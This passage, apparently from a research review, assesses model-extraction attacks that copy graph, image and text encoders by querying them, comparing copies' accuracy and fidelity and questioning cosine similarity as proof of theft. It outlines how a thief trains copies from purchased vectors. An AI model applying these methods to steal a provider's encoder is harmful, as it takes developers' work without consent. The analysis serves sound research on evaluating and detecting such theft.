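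The GAT copy scored higher than the target on four of the seven datasets, but on two of them the lead is within one standard error. The leads on the other two, Cora (3.6 points) and the electronics products dataset Ele-Computers (0.8 points), are between two and three standard errors, so sampling error is less likely to explain them. Xu and colleagues suggest that a smaller network smooths out noise in the target's vectors. They could test this by training the same small network on GraphCLIP's original task and checking whether it also scores higher than the target.

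Their experiments with narrower query sets separate the two measures further. These are the results on Books-History, a network of history books from a shop, where the target scored 53.32%:

| Source of queries | Design | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping data | GPS | 51.92% | 90.24% |
| | GAT | 50.14% | 85.67% |
| | GCN | 52.89% | 84.18% |
| Social media | GPS | 54.17% | 80.12% |
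| | GAT | 58.95% | 73.35% |
| | GCN | 57.28% | 67.34% |

Every copy made with social-media queries was more accurate but less faithful than the copy of the same design made with shopping queries. Xu and colleagues conclude that copies are most accurate and most faithful on data from the same domain as their queries. The fidelity results on this dataset fit that conclusion, but the accuracy results are a clear exception. One possible cause is uneven class sizes, since a copy that represents the books less well might default to a common label and be right more often. Measuring accuracy for each class would show whether this happened.

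### CLIP and newer image encoders

The same test applies to CLIP, where the user compares a photograph's vector with the vectors of sentences such as "a photo of a dog". Liu and colleagues scored their copy of CLIP's image encoder with newly trained classifiers, so the copy's high accuracy ratios don't show whether its vectors still match CLIP's text vectors.

The copy's vectors might not match the target's closely enough to give the same labels, because the cosines for competing labels can be close together. Suppose a photograph's cosine is 0.28 with the right sentence and 0.25 with the next best, and the two sentences have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, which puts their vectors 0.63 apart. To guarantee the same label even in the worst case, the copy's vector must be within $0.03/0.63 = 0.047$ of the target's, a cosine of about 0.999. If the copy's error pointed in a random direction in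 512 dimensions, a cosine of 0.9 would be enough to keep this label about 98% of the time. A copy's errors are unlikely to be random, so it is better to test its labels directly.

Running it requires only the text vectors. The thief already has them if the text encoder is public, and can buy one vector per label if it isn't. Xu and colleagues argue that their attack would work on any encoder that its developer has aligned with a public text encoder, including image and sound encoders, but they tested it only on graphs.

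For newer encoders, the right test depends on how the developers trained them. SigLIP2 learned to match images with texts, so a copy of it needs a zero-shot test as well as a probe. DINOv3 learned from images alone, so zero-shot classification is possible only if someone trains a text encoder to match it. Nearest-neighbour classification and image search would test its copy's vectors directly. The large image encoders in the experiments above (CLIP, ViT and MAE) date from 2022 or earlier, and researchers judged those copies by classifiers trained for each task, so the results can't establish how closely anyone could copy the vectors of SigLIP2 or DINOv3.

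### How far the small-image findings extend

The advantage of contrastive training did not carry over to text search. On small image datasets, Sha and colleagues got better copies with a contrastive loss than by matching vectors alone. Tamber and colleagues tried that loss on the Cohere encoder with 100,000 training texts. The copy trained with plain cosine matching had an average nDCG of 52.1, while those trained with the contrastive loss had 47.1 or 21.2, depending on the temperature. They had to guess the temperature because Sha and colleagues don't state it, and better tuning might close the gap. They also suggest that pushing texts apart hurts when the texts are similar.

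The source of the queries matters for graph encoders too, though the reason is uncertain. With 1,000 queries from OGBN-ArXiv, a network of research papers, Xu and colleagues' GAT copy averaged 67.3% accuracy and 82.9% fidelity on three other datasets. With 1,000 from PubMed, a network of medical papers, it averaged 53.3% accuracy and 64.3% fidelity, even though GraphCLIP had been trained on both sources. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the queries resemble the test data, but variety could explain it equally well, since OGBN-ArXiv covers 40 subjects and PubMed covers three. Variety might also explain why the house-number copies learned more from Tiny ImageNet than from house numbers.

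As with small images, accuracy and agreement both fall when a copy is much worse, but they can rank working copies differently.

Cosine similarity may not work as evidence of theft for encoders aligned with text. If two firms independently train graph encoders to match the same public text encoder, both will place a biology paper near the same text vector, so their embeddings may be similar although neither firm copied the other. The independent image encoders had no shared target to align their coordinates. Before using a high cosine similarity as evidence, an owner would have to measure it between independent encoders trained against the same text encoder.
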